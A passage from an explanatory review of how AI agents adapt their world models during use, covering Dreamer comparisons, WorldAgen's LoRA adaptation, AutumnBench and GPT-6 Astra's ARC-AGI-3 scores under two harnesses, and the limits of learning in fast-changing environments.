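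Gospodinov and colleagues compared their method with Dreamer, an established world model without the hidden parameter, using learning curves averaged over ten runs. When the target speed or the required skill changed, Dreamer failed and the new method largely solved the problem. When the physics changed, the new method did better than Dreamer with altered body weights and disturbed joints, but about the same in further tests that included wind, friction and a disabled motor. Dreamer has its own memory, which was apparently enough to cope with many of these changes.

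The new method also failed when the target speed changed every 200 steps. Gospodinov and colleagues suspect that it updates its estimate too slowly, and are trying to reduce the weight of older transitions. But its memory holds only 20 transitions, which are all replaced well before the next change, so outdated transitions probably don't fully explain the failure. Training may contribute, because it keeps one estimate fixed during each 50-step sequence even if the target changes partway through.

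### Updating the weights during use

A hidden parameter can describe only the kinds of variation that were present in training. To adapt to other kinds, an agent may have to change the model's weights. *WorldAgen* (Wan, Wang et al., 2026) does this with a network that both predicts camera images and controls a simulated robot arm. In a new scene, the arm first explores at random. The network then trains on the resulting images by adjusting a small set of added weights (LoRA). This training needs no instructions or examples of success, because each predicted image can be compared with the actual next image. The part of the network that outputs the arm's actions stays fixed, but it benefits from the adjusted layers it shares with the image predictor.

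Exploration and training together take a few minutes on one consumer graphics card. The gains are small. On CALVIN, a benchmark that gives the robot five tasks in a row, the average number completed rose from 3.87 to 3.93. On LIBERO, a set of ten longer tasks, the success rate rose from 75.5% to 79.0%. Most of this increase came from two tasks, and success on a third fell from 60% to 50%. A separate comparison in the paper lists 78.0% for what appears to be the unadapted model, so the benefit on LIBERO may be closer to one percentage point.

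In contrast, learning to predict images during the original training raised the CALVIN score from 2.96 to 3.87. At least on these benchmarks, the world model helped far more through its original training than through adaptation. Larger changes in physics might make adaptation more valuable.

Other methods combine or revise stored knowledge. *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (Jang et al., 2026) builds new models from a few examples and the agent's existing models. *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (2026) describes an agent that revises its memory during use, and reports better predictions and more completed tasks than with other world models.

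### Learning unfamiliar environments from recent history

A language model can also adapt without changing its weights if its input includes a record of the game so far. This approach needs no data beyond the current game, but the model has to choose informative actions and remember the results. AutumnBench and ARC-AGI-3 test this in single-agent environments.

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduced AutumnBench, a benchmark of 43 small grid worlds. An agent first explores a world without a goal and can reset it at will. It then has to fill in hidden parts of a scene, plan a route to a given arrangement of objects, or report when the world's rules change.

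The 517 people in the study did substantially better than five leading AI models. Warrier and colleagues attribute the gap to how people explore and how they revise their beliefs. But the study dates from October 2025, and results on ARC-AGI-3 have changed a great deal since then.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. The score depends on whether the player succeeds and how many actions it needs. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, published two verified results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model scored 62.7% with one version of the test software and 99.9% with another.

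The software, or harness, determines what the model keeps between requests. With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's earlier reasoning, which outsiders can't see, and condenses long conversations. For example, a model using the Standard harness might work out that a door opens two turns after someone presses a switch, but note only that the switch opens the door. It may then have to rediscover the delay.

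| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Preserving earlier reasoning made more difference than increasing the effort spent on each step. OpenAI had found something similar with its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that, with settings that kept earlier reasoning and condensed long conversations, the model solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

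The Standard score is the right one for comparing models from different companies because every model gets the same interface. Many reports instead compare Astra's 99.9%, which is not a Standard score, with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. Astra's score on that harness is 62.7%, still about eight times Sol's.

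ARC Prize also tested about 500 members of the public, and people can solve all the games. For each level, ARC Prize calculated the median number of actions among the people who finished it. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median on 96.0% of levels, and about half as many on average. Under these conditions, people therefore no longer have an advantage in learning unfamiliar environments on this benchmark. This result can't be used to predict how Astra would do on AutumnBench, which uses different questions to test what the agent has learned.

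Astra also wrote its own descriptions of the rules, in notes that listed objects, positions and planned moves in a code-like shorthand. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote programs for a maze with guards and moving patrols, including one that compared its predictions with what happened. This resembles Lehrach and colleagues' method, except that Astra had no rulebook and revised its programs during play. The language models Aguilar Martín tested failed to infer a missing rule, but they were earlier and learned from examples that someone else had selected.

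The patrols in that maze follow deterministic rules, as everything in ARC-AGI-3 does, so Astra can rely on a patrol's rule once it has worked it out. A human guard, however, might change his route after someone slips past, and the old program would then predict the wrong corridor.

### When adaptation comes too late

These methods could all learn with little risk. Lehrach and colleagues' agent began with five complete games, and WorldAgen's arm could move at random for minutes without breaking anything. A robotaxi at its first dark junction can't safely try random manoeuvres to see how other drivers respond, and a city can't let an epidemic grow just to measure its infection rate.

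The environment also has to change more slowly than the agent learns. Suppose the rate at which drivers yield alternates between 90% and 30% every 50 merges. A car that averages its last 100 merges always includes 50 from each rate, so its estimate stays near 60%, which is never right. Averaging the last ten works better. Ten merges after a switch, the typical error is 10 to 14 percentage points, and the car can use the estimate for the other 40. But if the rate switches every five merges, the ten-merge average also stays near 60%, and a shorter memory would contain too few merges to measure the rate well. The car could then do better only by finding a pattern in the switches, such as a link to the time of day.

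Other agents may change because the learner has adapted. In Go, new adversaries beat KataGo after it had learned to resist the old ones. An adaptive agent can face the same problem within a single match if its opponent notices what it has learned.

Even when the change is slow enough to learn during play, the timing of the evidence matters. A car that needs ten merges to learn how often drivers in a new town yield will have a poor estimate during those ten if it learns only from its own attempts. If it watches ten other cars merge while it waits on the slip road, it can have a useful estimate before its first attempt, provided drivers treat it like any other car.
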